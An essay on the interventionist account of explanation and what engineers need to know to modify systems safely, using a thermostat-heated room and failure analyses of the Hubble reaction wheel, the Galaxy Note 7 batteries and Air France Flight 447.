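# Understanding why engineered systems behave as they do: knowledge of what would change under intervention

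## What does it mean to understand why a system behaves as it does?

Understanding why something happens takes more than knowing that it happens. A householder may know that a room gets cold on the coldest nights of the year without knowing why. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what the missing knowledge consists of. One influential answer is the interventionist account of explanation, developed chiefly by the philosopher James Woodward, partly with Christopher Hitchcock. On this account, a person understands why a system behaves as it does when they can say how its behaviour would change if someone altered parts of it. The idea has clear appeal for engineers, whose work involves altering systems. It matters more now that AI writes a large share of new code, because the people who must later change that code did not work it out themselves.

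The account grew out of dissatisfaction with the view that every successful explanation must appeal to a law, which *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* (Woodward and Hitchcock 2003) describes as dominant in the second half of the twentieth century. In the best-known version of that view, from the philosopher Carl Hempel, explaining an event meant deducing it from a law together with the facts of the case. The philosopher Wesley Salmon found a counterexample. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so Mr Jones fails to get pregnant. The deduction is sound, but it doesn't explain why he fails to get pregnant. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward 2000) argues that this is because the pills make no difference, since Mr Jones would not get pregnant without them either. For Woodward, an explanation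 has to cite factors that someone could in principle use to change the outcome.

### A heated room

Take a room that loses 100 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outdoors. Its electric heater can deliver at most 2,000 W, and a thermostat set to 20 °C runs the heater just hard enough to hold that temperature. At 5 °C outdoors the room loses 1,500 W, the heater draws 1,500 W to replace it, and the room stays at 20 °C. At -5 °C the room would need 2,500 W. It gets 2,000 W, enough to keep it only 20 degrees warmer than the street, so it falls to 15 °C. (These figures describe the room once it has settled, and they ignore sunshine, cooking and visitors.)

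Why is the room at 15 °C? An answer needs variables, meaning properties or quantities that can take at least two values. Here the outcome is the room's temperature, Y. Four variables bear on it: the outdoor temperature O, the heater's maximum power H, the heat L that the room loses per degree, and the thermostat setting S. As long as it is colder outdoors than the thermostat setting, one formula connects them:

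Y = the smaller of S and (O + H/L)

This example fits the standard form that Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) give explanations in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*. An explanation includes a generalisation, Y = g(X1, ..., Xn), where g is the rule that turns the values of the X variables into a value of Y. It also includes the actual values of those variables, here O = -5, H = 2,000, L = 100 and S = 20. Together these give the actual outcome, -5 + 20 = 15. Hempel could accept this much. Hitchcock and Woodward also require the generalisation to give the right value of Y when someone or something sets the X variables to at least some other values. This means we must be able to use it to answer what-if questions about how the outcome would change under a stated intervention, as we can for many such questions about the cold room.

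| Change, starting from -5 °C outdoors | O + H/L | Room settles at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 °C | 15 °C |
| Outdoor temperature rises to 5 °C | 25 °C | 20 °C |
| Better glazing cuts the loss to 80 W per degree | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| A 2,500 W heater replaces the old one | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Thermostat goes up to 22 °C | 15 °C | 15 °C |
| Heater goes off | -5 °C | -5 °C |

Turning up the thermostat does nothing here because the heater is already at full power. At 5 °C outdoors, it would have raised the heater's output to 1,700 W and the room's temperature to 22 °C. Hitchcock and Woodward use the term "testing intervention" for a change that should alter the outcome if the generalisation is right. They would not count turning the thermostat up here, but they would count turning it down to 12 °C, since the room should then cool to 12 °C.

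An explanation of this form does not require a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward accept a rough formula relating one plant's height to the water and fertiliser it gets, provided that the formula is approximately right about what more water or more fertiliser would do. They count this as an explanation, though a shallow one. The formula for the room is similarly limited, and it stops holding if somebody props the door open. Its range of invariance is the set of interventions and surrounding conditions under which it continues to hold.

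### What counts as an intervention

Here, "intervention" means a change to one variable that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four conditions that Woodward and Hitchcock place on interventions, and each rules out a way of reaching a false conclusion about the heater.

To test whether heating power affects a room's temperature, an experimenter must have full control over the new power level. If the experimenter plugs in a second heater of 500 W on a 5 °C day, the thermostat cuts the main heater to 1,000 W, the total stays at 1,500 W, and the room does not warm. The experimenter's action must also affect the temperature only through heating power. Opening a window to reach the cable would break this condition, because the open window changes the temperature too. The change in power must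 not result from something that separately affects the temperature. An experimenter who turns the heater down only when the sun comes out will find that the room stays warm, and may wrongly conclude that heating power has no effect. Finally, the other influences on the room's temperature must stay the same.

Woodward illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both low readings and storms, so the two tend to occur together. To test whether the reading causes the storm, Woodward imagines setting the dial to randomly chosen positions and nailing it in place. Air pressure can then no longer move the dial, so the reading is no longer correlated with the weather.

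The same distinction applies to counterfactual dependence, the relation in which an outcome would have been different if some other factor had been different. "If the heater had been drawing 1,000 W, it would have been 10 °C outdoors" is true in one sense, because someone reading the meter could infer the outdoor temperature. Woodward calls this a passive counterfactual. "If someone had set the heater to 1,000 W, it would have been 10 °C outdoors" is an active counterfactual, and it is false. For explanation, only the active kind of dependence counts, where an intervention changes the factor.

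One objection is that nobody can set the outdoor temperature. Woodward replies that the generalisation only has to describe correctly what would happen if the temperature changed, and that a cold front can serve as an intervention, just as a person's action can, if it meets the conditions. Another objection is that the definition of an intervention is circular because it is full of causal language. This is a real problem for anyone who hoped to define causation in non-causal terms, but much less of one for an engineer. To test whether the heater warms the room, the engineer must know some causal facts about the switch and the window, but need not already know whether the heater warms the room.

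### Three people and one room

Three people might each claim to understand the room. The first has studied a winter's logs of heater power, indoor temperature and outdoor temperature. The second can name every part, and the third can fill in the table above.

The log reader is good at prediction. On any day when the heater is running below full power, the outdoor temperature is 20 minus the power in watts divided by 100, so a reading of 1,500 W means it is 5 °C outside and a reading of zero means it is 20 °C. But if someone switches the heater off when it is 5 °C outside, the outdoor temperature stays at 5 °C and the room cools to the same temperature.

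If the winter was mild, the indoor temperature in the logs is a flat 20 °C at every level of power, and the log reader may conclude that the heater has no effect on the room. This puzzle is called "Friedman's thermostat" after the economist Milton Friedman, who used the analogy for a central bank managing the money supply (*A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships*, 2017). In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple controller that holds one quantity steady against a randomly varying disturbance. The controller's output had a correlation of -0.999 with the disturbance, which the controller did not sense directly, but only 0.002 with the quantity it was constantly acting on. In the room, this would mean that heater power tracks the weather almost perfectly and shows no relation to the indoor temperature. Kennaway argues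 that more data would not help, because holding a quantity constant is what destroys the correlation.

Regression on logged data can sometimes recover causal effects, however. The blog post *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) describes a house whose owner measures the outdoor temperature each morning and adjusts the heating with small errors. With enough data, an ordinary regression of indoor temperature on outdoor temperature and heating recovers the true effect of each. The errors act as a small accidental experiment, but only if they are independent of everything else that affects the indoor temperature. That independence is itself a fact about causes, and someone who has only the logs does not know whether it holds.

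The same difficulty arises in systems other than thermostats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two sets of equations that imply the same correlations among three measured quantities but different results under intervention. In a household version, cold weather goes with high heater power and a high electricity bill. The heater may cause part of the bill, or it may run on gas while the weather drives the bill by some other route. With the right coefficients, both explanations fit the same records, but turning down the heater saves electricity only if the first is true. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models of a standard type, observational data do not determine the answers to questions about interventions.

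The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges such questions in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the last two with questions about a headache. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is about doing. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about imagining, since it concerns what would have happened without the pill. The log reader can answer questions about seeing but can only guess at the answers to the other two kinds.

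The person who can name the parts lacks different knowledge. They can say what the heater, the thermostat, its sensor and the panes of glass are for, but that doesn't settle whether turning up the thermostat will help when it is -5 °C outside. To work that out, they need to combine two facts: the heater's maximum output is 2,000 W, and the room loses 100 W per degree. A list of parts is also much less than what philosophers mean by a mechanism, which includes how the parts act and how their organisation produces the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a school of "new mechanists" who commonly want a good deal of this detail and don't count a bare relation between input and output, even a correct one, as a mechanistic explanation. They could fairly object that the table gives the room's behaviour but shows very little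 of how that behaviour is produced.

Someone who can work out what would happen if a system were changed has the knowledge that the interventionist account identifies with understanding why the system behaves as it does. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski defends this view in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009), where he argues that understanding consists of knowledge about relations of dependence. In his account, people show that they understand a thing by being able to control, predict and explain it, and to repair it when it fails. He holds that, other things being equal, people understand a thing more deeply when they can control it over a wider range.

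Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, accepts the interventionist account of explanation but denies that having an explanation is enough for understanding. Siegel uses a story from the philosopher David Lewis, in which Lewis writes a letter of recommendation and the candidate gets the job, meets a partner there, and eventually has grandchildren. "The letter caused the grandchildren to exist" is true, and it answers a what-if question, but it baffles anyone who hears it without context. Adding the job, the partner and the children removes the bafflement. Adding instead that the letter went by post, and that someone on the hiring committee admired Lewis, does not, although by Siegel's reckoning it answers just as many what-if questions. Siegel concludes that understanding also requires grasping how each step bears on the outcome. But the example also gives a good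 reason to ask *which* what-if questions a person can answer, because the number of answers is not a very good measure for someone who intends to change things. The version that remains baffling lacks answers about what happened between the job and the grandchildren, and anyone who wanted to alter those events would need them.

### Safe modification

A person who only watches the room can do well with correlations, but someone who changes it cannot rely on them, because the change may break the arrangement that produced them, as the nail did to the barometer. Suppose the coldest day in the logs was 5 °C and the heater never drew more than 1,500 W. The landlord sees that 500 W of capacity has never been used and fits a cheaper 1,500 W model. The old records remain accurate, but on the next night at -5 °C the room falls to 10 °C, five degrees colder than with the old heater. The what-if reasoner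 could have predicted that temperature before the landlord bought the new heater.

The landlord's change was not a safe modification, which is a change that has its intended effect without unacceptable side effects. Software engineers use much the same idea. ISO 25000's *Maintainability*, which lists the qualities that make software easy to maintain, describes modifiability as the degree to which people can modify a product effectively and efficiently "without introducing defects or degrading existing product quality". It lists the ability to assess the impact of an intended change as a separate quality, analysability. NASA's software handbook prescribes retesting after changes because a fix or a new feature can disrupt parts that worked before and have no evident connection with it.

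The second half of the definition is harder to satisfy. Better glazing has its intended effect, since the room now stays at 20 °C when it is -5 °C outside. But if the draught through the old windows kept the walls dry, the room is now damp. The formula for Y is still correct, but it doesn't include dampness. Woodward and Hitchcock always define an intervention relative to a particular outcome, so a change that qualifies as an intervention with respect to temperature may not qualify with respect to mould. A safe modification therefore requires what-if answers about every outcome people care about, including those nobody thought to write down. People also have to judge which effects are unacceptable, because a formula can't determine this.

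This is manageable with one room. An AI-built system (one whose design or code came mostly from AI, whether or not people reviewed it) may have thousands of variables, and there may be nobody who has ever known its formula. Is the what-if reasoner's capacity enough for people to change such a system safely, or do they also need a description of the mechanism? If what-if knowledge is enough, a team could in principle gain it without examining the system's internals, by making changes under controlled conditions and recording what follows. If it is not enough, someone has to work out how the system's parts produce its behavior, however much code there is to read.

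## Is understanding why a kind of knowledge or an ability?

The what-if reasoner can work out how cold the room will get after a change, and the log reader cannot. Philosophers known as reductionists hold that understanding why something happens is a kind of knowledge, usually knowledge of its cause. Their opponents hold that it is an ability, which people may lack even when they know the cause. The disagreement matters when engineers hand a system over to a new team. If the reductionists are right, the old team can write down why the system behaves as it does, and anyone who reads and believes the document will understand why. If understanding is an ability, the new team could know everything in the document and still be unable to work out what a change would do.

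### Knowing the cause

According to reductionists, to understand why p is to know that p because of q, where p is what happened and q is its cause. On this view, a tenant understands why the room is at 15 °C if they know that it is because the heater cannot keep up with the cold. Sliwa argued in *Knowing and understanding* (2013) that understanding is a way of knowing. In *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Palmira argues against a later version of Sliwa's view, on which people understand why p if and only if they have enough knowledge of why p. Sliwa supports this later version with judgements about how people use "know why" and "understand why". For example, it would usually sound odd to say that the tenant knows why the room is cold but doesn't understand why.

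Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* retells a standard counterexample from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A family comes home to find their house burned down, and the fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy believes the chief, who is a reliable source, so he seems to know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. Pritchard denies that the boy understands why it burned down, because the boy has no idea how faulty wiring might start a fire.

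Grimm replies that there are two ways of knowing a cause, and compares them with two ways of knowing a sum. Someone who reads 207 + 86 = 293 off a calculator knows the sum but doesn't see that it must be true. Telling them that it must be doesn't help, because they can take that on trust too. Similarly, the boy may just accept what the chief says, or he may grasp how the fire depended on the wiring, and so see that with sound wiring, and everything else the same, the house would still be standing. For Grimm, this grasp is the knowledge of causes that gives understanding.

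On this view the boy understands a little and the chief understands much more. Grimm makes the same point with an example about onions. A cook who knows that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions has some understanding of why. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can add that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect, and that an onion without them would not. If we rejected the cook's understanding for lacking the chemistry, we could reject the chemist's for lacking the physics, and very little everyday understanding would be left.

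Grimm still considers understanding why a kind of knowledge, but also counts grasping as a kind of ability that lets people answer what-if questions. This concedes a good deal to the view that understanding why is an ability.

### Being able to use it

Alison Hills gives the best-known list of the abilities involved in *Understanding Why* (2016). As Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, sets it out, someone who understands why p believes that p and that q is the reason, and can also:

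- follow somebody else's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in their own words;
- conclude that p, or probably p, from the information that q;
- conclude that p*, or probably p*, from the information that q*, where p* and q* are similar to p and q but not the same;
- give q as the explanation when they learn that p;
- give q* as the explanation when they learn that p*.

The fourth ability matters most to anyone who plans to change something. A person who has it can infer from "the room is at 15 °C because it is -5 °C outside and the heater is at its limit" that "if it were -8 °C, the room would be at 12 °C". The boy might repeat the chief's words perfectly and still be unable to make this kind of inference about the fire.

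Some reductionists accept that understanding requires abilities but reply that knowledge requires the same ones. Morita reports two such arguments. Emily Sullivan (2018) points out that a detective who knows about an affair must be able to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. Sullivan also describes a fire that started when 9-volt batteries touched a cardboard box, and suggests that anyone who knows this was the cause could also conclude that AA batteries would not have started it. Xingming Hu (2019) imagines a child who says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it. Hu says that she doesn't know the cause if she has no idea what would have happened had she not pushed it, and that she must also be able to rule out other causes, such as having named her dog Mia.

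Morita answers that both arguments confuse the abilities people need to learn a cause with the abilities they gain by understanding it. For example, Alice reads in a good chemistry textbook that the ammonia molecule is polar (its electric charge is unevenly spread) because it is shaped like a three-sided pyramid. She needs some judgement to pick a reliable textbook, but that judgement doesn't enable her to work out that a flat, triangular ammonia molecule would not be polar, or that the bent water molecule is. The child can answer Hu's questions because she already knows what "cause" means. Morita can say that a car crash near the station would still have happened if the cat had not been sitting on the keyboard, without having any idea what caused the crash.

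Harder questions separate knowing why from understanding why. A student who has learned that the earth's rotation makes typhoons turn anticlockwise in the northern hemisphere can say what would happen if the earth turned the other way. But the same student may not know whether the rotation has the same effect on water going down a bathtub drain, or may wrongly expect that it does. Someone who understood the explanation would realise that the rotation matters only for very large movements of air or water.

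Hu had already conceded that knowing a cause isn't enough for a sophisticated understanding, and Morita concedes that at a low level knowing and understanding are often interchangeable. Neither says exactly which what-if questions separate the two levels. Morita distinguishes both arguments from Sliwa's, which appeals to additional knowledge instead of shared abilities. Morita takes cases like Alice's to show that understanding why can't be reduced to knowing facts at all, but Sliwa could reply that Alice only lacks some facts about how charges cancel out.

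I think this reply works only up to a point. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion, no matter how many more premises Achilles persuades it to accept.

Grimm notes that the philosopher Paul Boghossian concluded that accepting premises is different from seeing what follows from them. Alice could learn every missing fact about charges and still fail to put them together. Similarly, adding pages to a handover document can't guarantee that its readers will draw the right conclusions. This hardly matters for a simple system like the heated room, because anyone who knows the formula needs only school arithmetic to use it. It matters much more in a large program, where working out what a known fact implies may take days.

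Understanding may also differ from knowledge in being compatible with luck. Grimm discusses a case from Jonathan Kvanvig in which a reader in a room full of falsified history books happens to pick up the only accurate one. Kvanvig thinks this reader can understand the events the book explains but does not know about them, because they could easily have picked a false book. An engineer who happens to pick up the one current manual from a shelf of obsolete ones is in a similar position. A change the engineer makes using that manual may work, but colleagues would have had little reason to trust it beforehand.

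### More and less understanding

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, say that understanding consists in the ability to make correct what-if inferences. People understand more when they can make more of these inferences and make them more precisely. But they recommend concentrating on the inferences that matter in theory or in practice. A landlord, for example, gains more from one right answer about the coldest night of the year than from fifty about mild afternoons. They also say that other people can check whether somebody understands. The feeling of having understood is unreliable, so we find out whether somebody understands the room by asking them questions about it.

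Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* starts from the understanding of a whole phenomenon, such as a machine or an economy. On this account, people understand a phenomenon when they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. Accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict, because a model may have to simplify to cover more or leave things out to avoid errors.

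Such a model also records what does *not* depend on what, and Dellsén argues that this allows understanding without an explanation. One example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavy things fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, yet the pair is heavier than either stone and should fall faster than both. It can't do both, so the speed of fall does not depend on weight. This doesn't explain why things fall as fast as they do, but Dellsén counts it as some understanding of how they fall. Engineers rely on such knowledge whenever they change one part of a system without rechecking another that does not depend on it. Dellsén also cites facts that may have no explanation, such as the strength of the electromagnetic force. A physicist who discovered that nothing explained it would understand electromagnetism better than one who was still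 unsure.

Dellsén also discusses Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which placed electrons in fixed orbits. The model explained the pattern of light that atoms give off, but it assumed the fixed orbits without explaining them. Dellsén argues that it still improved people's understanding of the atom by showing what depends on it. This kind of understanding helps people modify systems safely. Someone who asks only why the room is cold may never find out that the draughty windows kept the walls dry. Asking what depends on the draught gives them a chance to find out before the new glazing goes in. Dellsén agrees that understanding *why* something happens involves an explanation, so this account broadens the subject more than it contradicts the others.

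### Three engineers

Suppose three engineers look after the heated room. Mira has memorised the earlier table of changes and their correct results. Rosa knows that the room settles at the temperature where the heat coming in equals the heat going out, and she works out each answer from that. Sam types each question into a reliable simulator. All three give the same answers to every question in the table.

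Then a tenant installs a rack of computers that gives off 800 W day and night. Nobody listed this change, and the formula has no variable for it.

Mira has no row for the computers, so she can't say what they will do. A longer table would help only with factors its author had thought of, and it would soon become unmanageable. With ten possible values for each variable, four variables need 10,000 rows and eight need 100 million. On Sliwa's view, Mira can still have some understanding, provided she also knows that the room is cold because the heater is at its limit. Grimm would want to know whether she sees how the temperature depends on the heater or only remembers the rows. Dellsén might count the rows as a very incomplete model, since on that account people can hold a model in mind as a set of statements. For Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, reciting an answer is not inferring it, so Mira's memorised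 answers don't show understanding. But her answers to the listed questions are as good as Rosa's, so an examiner can tell the two apart only by asking about something that isn't in the table.

On every view, Rosa has understanding, and she can work out both the benefit and the unwanted side effect of the computers. At -5 °C outdoors, the room needs 2,500 W to stay at 20 °C. The computers supply 800 W and the heater can supply the other 1,700 W, so the room no longer gets cold. At 15 °C outdoors, the room needs only 500 W. The heater switches off, but the computers still give off 800 W, so the room settles at 23 °C.

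Sam's simulator has boxes only for the outdoor temperature, the heater's maximum power, the heat loss and the thermostat setting. Sam adds the computers' power to the heater's and enters the total, 2,800 W, as the heater's maximum power. The simulator correctly gives 20 °C for the cold night. It also gives 20 °C for the mild day, which is three degrees too low, because it treats all 2,800 W as heat that the thermostat can turn off. The simulator is reliable for the questions it can represent, but Sam can't tell that this isn't one of them. A reliable AI model that accepted questions in plain language could give the right answer in both cases, as long as Sam thought to mention that the computers run all the time.

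The views differ most about Sam. A reductionist can say that Sam knows each correct answer once the simulator has given it, much as the boy knew about the wiring. Dellsén holds that understanding happens in people's minds, so a model that exists only inside the simulator gives Sam none. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, by contrast, treat models as external aids to reasoning, and hold that scientific understanding belongs to a community's collective ability to reason about things and manipulate them. One example they use is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods can divide sharply even though no resident insists on living apart. Running such a model on a computer can help researchers understand segregation better, even if they could never trace every move in their heads.

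By that standard, relying on a tool doesn't disqualify Sam, and Sam and the simulator together may understand a good deal about the room. But Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also distinguish understanding a model from understanding the world with it, and Sam has little grasp of either the simulator or the room. Rosa could use the same simulator more safely. She would question its answer for the mild day, because she knows a thermostat can't switch off the tenant's computers.

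## What must an explanation tell an engineer who wants to change the system?

Rosa could predict what the tenant's computers would do because she knew how the heat entering and leaving a room determines its temperature. Engineers who investigate a failure want similar knowledge because they usually hope to prevent a recurrence. Philosophers had done very little work on explanation in engineering, according to the plan for the Belgian research project *Explanation in the Engineering Sciences*. González Barman and van Eck (2020) discuss it in detail in *IBE in engineering science*. "IBE" stands for inference to the best explanation, which means comparing the available explanations and accepting the one that explains best.

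Engineers judge explanations partly by standards familiar from other sciences. A good explanation should be simple, fit what engineers already know about such systems, account for all the symptoms, and answer a wide range of what-if questions. If two bulbs on separate branches of a circuit are both dark, for example, a failed power supply is a simpler explanation than two broken bulbs. González Barman and van Eck add a standard they call redesign utility, by which a good explanation of a malfunction should help engineers predict the dependences in the redesigned system as well as in the one that failed.

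### The Hubble reaction wheel

Their simplest example is a reaction wheel on the Hubble space telescope. The wheel contains a heavy rotor, and speeding it up or slowing it down turns the telescope the opposite way. In the original design, the wheel's bearings got too hot. Engineers traced the heat to the rotor's rapid spin, which put a heavy load on the bearings. The load deformed the small balls inside them, and the deformed balls produced friction, which generated heat. The proposed solution was to use larger balls.

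Woodward's what-if questions concern how past events in this chain could have gone differently, such as whether the bearings would have overheated if the load had been lighter. A designer also needs to ask about future changes, so González Barman and van Eck borrow a form of question from Erik Weber and colleagues, which asks what would happen if a component *i* of the original system, which has property *e′*, were replaced by one with property *e*. Here *i* is the set of bearing balls, *e′* is their small size and *e* is a larger size. The chain of causes suggests that larger balls would deform less under the same load, and so produce less friction and less heat.

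"The bearings overheated because of friction" is also a true explanation, but a designer who had only that would have to guess whether to use a better lubricant, a slower rotor or larger balls. From the full chain, the designer can see that a slower rotor would help too but would make the wheel worse at turning the telescope.

González Barman and van Eck present redesign utility as a standard specific to engineering. This seems too strong, because a doctor who explains an illness often wants to predict what a treatment would do. The forward-looking question also seems close to Woodward's, since anyone who knows that larger balls *would have* kept the bearings cool can probably predict that larger balls *will* keep them cool. But the prediction is about a wheel that nobody has built yet, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that the rest of the new wheel will work like the old one.

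### The Galaxy Note 7

In the summer of 2016, some of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire. Samsung's engineers blamed faulty batteries from one supplier, Samsung SDI, and the company switched to another. Phones with the new batteries caught fire too, and Samsung acknowledged that "we did not correctly identify the issue the first time". The SDI batteries were faulty, but that was no reason to expect the other supplier's batteries to be safe.

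Samsung presented a fuller account in January 2017. It said that the negative electrode in the first set of batteries was bent, and that its tip lay in a curved part of the battery. In the second set, it said, rough edges left by welding had pierced the separator, the layer that keeps the electrodes apart, and some batteries lacked insulating tape. UL, an independent company that Samsung had hired, listed more causes for each set. For the first set, it cited deformed corners, a thin separator, and the mechanical stress of repeated charging and discharging. For the second, it cited the missing tape, sharp protrusions, and a thin separator.

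González Barman and van Eck consider UL's explanations deeper because they cite more causal factors and so can be used to answer more what-if questions. Knowing about the thin separator seems especially useful to a designer, since it contributed to both sets of fires and a thicker one might help no matter who makes the battery. But the number of factors is a crude measure of depth. UL described combinations of factors that made a short circuit likely, and we can't tell from such a list whether a thicker separator would have prevented one if the sharp edges had remained.

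Another company, Instrumental, had proposed a different explanation before Samsung gave its own. It found that a battery and its adhesive were together 5.2 mm thick, the same as the depth of the pocket that held them. Batteries swell as they age, so engineers usually leave about 10% of spare height, or roughly 0.5 mm in this case. González Barman and van Eck treat the missing space as a major cause of the fires, although neither Samsung's explanation nor UL's, as they report them, mentions it. A manufacturer who accepted only Instrumental's explanation would have made the pocket deeper but left the sharp edges inside the battery.

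### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic. Investigators did not find its flight recorders for two years, and until then had to rely mainly on weather data, debris and 24 fault messages the aircraft had sent automatically. González Barman and van Eck trace the explanations experts proposed during and after this period. These explanations differ in what they imply about how to prevent another crash.

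| Explanation | Change it suggests |
|---|---|
| Lightning disabled the electronics | Better protection against lightning |
| Ice blocked the airspeed sensors | Sensors that resist ice, and radar that detects it |
| The pilots did not notice that thrust was too low | Thrust controls that visibly move, and engine indicators closer to the pilots' line of sight |
| The pilots did not know they were stalling | Clearer warnings, a new display and better training |
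| One pilot could not tell that another was pulling back on the controls | Controls that move together |

Lightning strikes many airliners every year and had not brought one down for more than 40 years, which counted against the simple explanation that lightning was to blame. One of the fault messages pointed to the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Their failure explained why the autopilot and the automatic thrust control had switched off. In 2010, a team working on a documentary for the BBC and the American series *Nova* proposed that supercooled water, which stays liquid below 0 °C until it touches something, had frozen in the tubes.

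That could not be the whole explanation, because the team's simulations showed that pilots could keep control without airspeed readings by raising the nose 5° and setting the throttle to 85%. The team suggested that the crew missed the low thrust among all the alarms and let the aircraft stall, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It supposed that turbulence and the severity of the stall then made recovery very hard.

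The flight recorders showed that this last part was wrong. Over several minutes, one co-pilot had pulled back on the stick much of the time, and the French accident investigators concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling. So practising stall recovery would do little to help such pilots unless they also had a better way to recognise a stall. Some experts therefore recommended showing pilots the angle at which the wing meets the air, which normally went only to the onboard computers.

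The stall warning also made the situation worse. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the computer began receiving usable readings again and the warning came back on. A designer who knew only that the crew had failed to respond to the warning might have made it louder, which would have discouraged the correct action even more.

Engineers already knew that the sensors could fail in extreme weather. Incidents involving them occurred every week in 2008, and Airbus had begun replacing them with an improved type. Better sensors might have prevented this crash, but they would not have helped a crew that lost its airspeed readings for some other reason. A clearer stall warning could help in both cases.

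### Writing a failure as equations

In these cases, the reader has to notice which questions an explanation answers. González Barman (2022), in *Procedure for assessing the quality of explanations in failure analysis*, proposes a way to check this. The analyst rewrites the explanation as structural equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes, and then checks which relevant what-if questions the equations can answer. The procedure helps the analyst find weak points in an explanation, compare it with its rivals and recommend a redesign. González Barman applies it to a collapse in a convention centre and to a broken vehicle shaft.

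A simplified shaft with invented figures shows how such a check can work. Suppose that a solid steel shaft 20 mm in diameter snapped, and that the failure report reads "the shaft broke because of an overload". To turn this into equations, the analyst needs the torque T (the twisting force, here 400 newton-metres), the diameter d, the strength R of the steel, and the stress τ that the twisting produces. For a solid round shaft, the standard formula is:

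τ = 16T / (πd³)

The shaft breaks if the stress τ is greater than the steel's strength R. With these figures, τ is 255 megapascals (MPa). If R is only 240 MPa, the equations correctly predict that the shaft will break.

They also show what would have happened in cases that the report's one sentence did not cover. At a torque of 350 N·m, the stress would have been 223 MPa and the shaft would have held. It would also have held if the steel could have withstood 300 MPa. With a diameter of 22 mm instead of 20, the stress would have been 191 MPa, because stress is inversely proportional to the cube of the diameter. A designer reading a rival report that attributed the failure only to weak steel would learn that stronger steel would have held, but would have no reason to consider a thicker shaft.

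The weak point is the torque, which the equations assume to be 400 N·m without showing where that value came from or whether it would be the same in a different shaft.

Suppose the torque came from a sudden jolt, and the shaft had to absorb a fixed amount of energy by twisting. A 22 mm shaft of the same length is 46% stiffer, so it twists less and the peak torque rises with the square of the diameter, to 484 N·m. The stress then falls only to 231 MPa, instead of the 191 MPa it would reach if the torque were unchanged. The new shaft survives by a small margin, but the joint at its end must withstand 21% more torque and may break instead.

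### Structural changes

The thicker shaft changes the value of an existing variable, the diameter. Many redesigns go further and make a structural change, which replaces one of the dependences inside the system. Suppose the landlord removes the thermostat from the heated room and leaves the heater running at full power. The room's temperature Y is no longer the smaller of S and (O + H/L), because there is no thermostat setting S.

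Someone who knows the two dependences behind the formula can still predict the room's temperature. First, the thermostat makes the heater deliver whatever power P will hold the room at S, up to the heater's maximum H. Second, the room settles at Y = O + P/L, where O is the outdoor temperature and L is the heat lost per degree. The landlord has replaced the first dependence with P = H and left the second alone. When it is 15 °C outside, the room will therefore settle at 15 + 2,000/100 = 35 °C.

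This prediction works because the room is modular in this respect, meaning that one dependence can change without changing the other. If removing the thermostat also left a hole in the wall, L would rise and the prediction would be too high. To predict the result of a structural change, an engineer has to know each dependence separately and which ones the change will leave intact.

### Cartwright's objection

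Some philosophers have held that all causal systems are modular. Nancy Cartwright disagrees, and in *Modularity* (2001) she distinguishes two versions of the claim. The first uses modularity as defined above. The second holds that each effect in a system has a cause of its own, which could be used to alter that effect and nothing else.

Cartwright argues mainly against the second version, using a toaster. When the toast is ready, a sensor expands in the heat and completes a circuit. This releases a lever, which moves the toast rack and breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it must move exactly as the lever does. In an intact toaster, no separate cause moves only the rack, but the lever clearly causes the rack to move.

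Cartwright also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing all the others. If every causal system had to be modular, then either nobody could build such a device or its parts would not affect one another causally, and neither conclusion is attractive.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends modularity, points out that the lever is not the complete cause of either effect. The rack moves only if the bolts hold, and the bolts have nothing to do with breaking the circuit. On this view, the bolts are the separate cause that Cartwright could not find. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes this a toaster of this design, so they help explain why its dependences exist rather than being another cause within those dependences.

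A designer has reason to side with Hausman here, because a designer can unbolt the rack. But Cartwright is right that the result would be a different device. No one can work out how the rack will move in the new toaster just from knowing how it moved in the old one.

Another of Cartwright's examples, the carburettor, challenges the first version of the claim, the version that matters more for redesign. A carburettor mixes fuel with air for an engine, and the shape of a single chamber helps determine how strongly several factors affect the flow of fuel. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one of these effects changes the others too. Making one part do several jobs saves space and material, so efficient designs may be especially likely to lack modularity.

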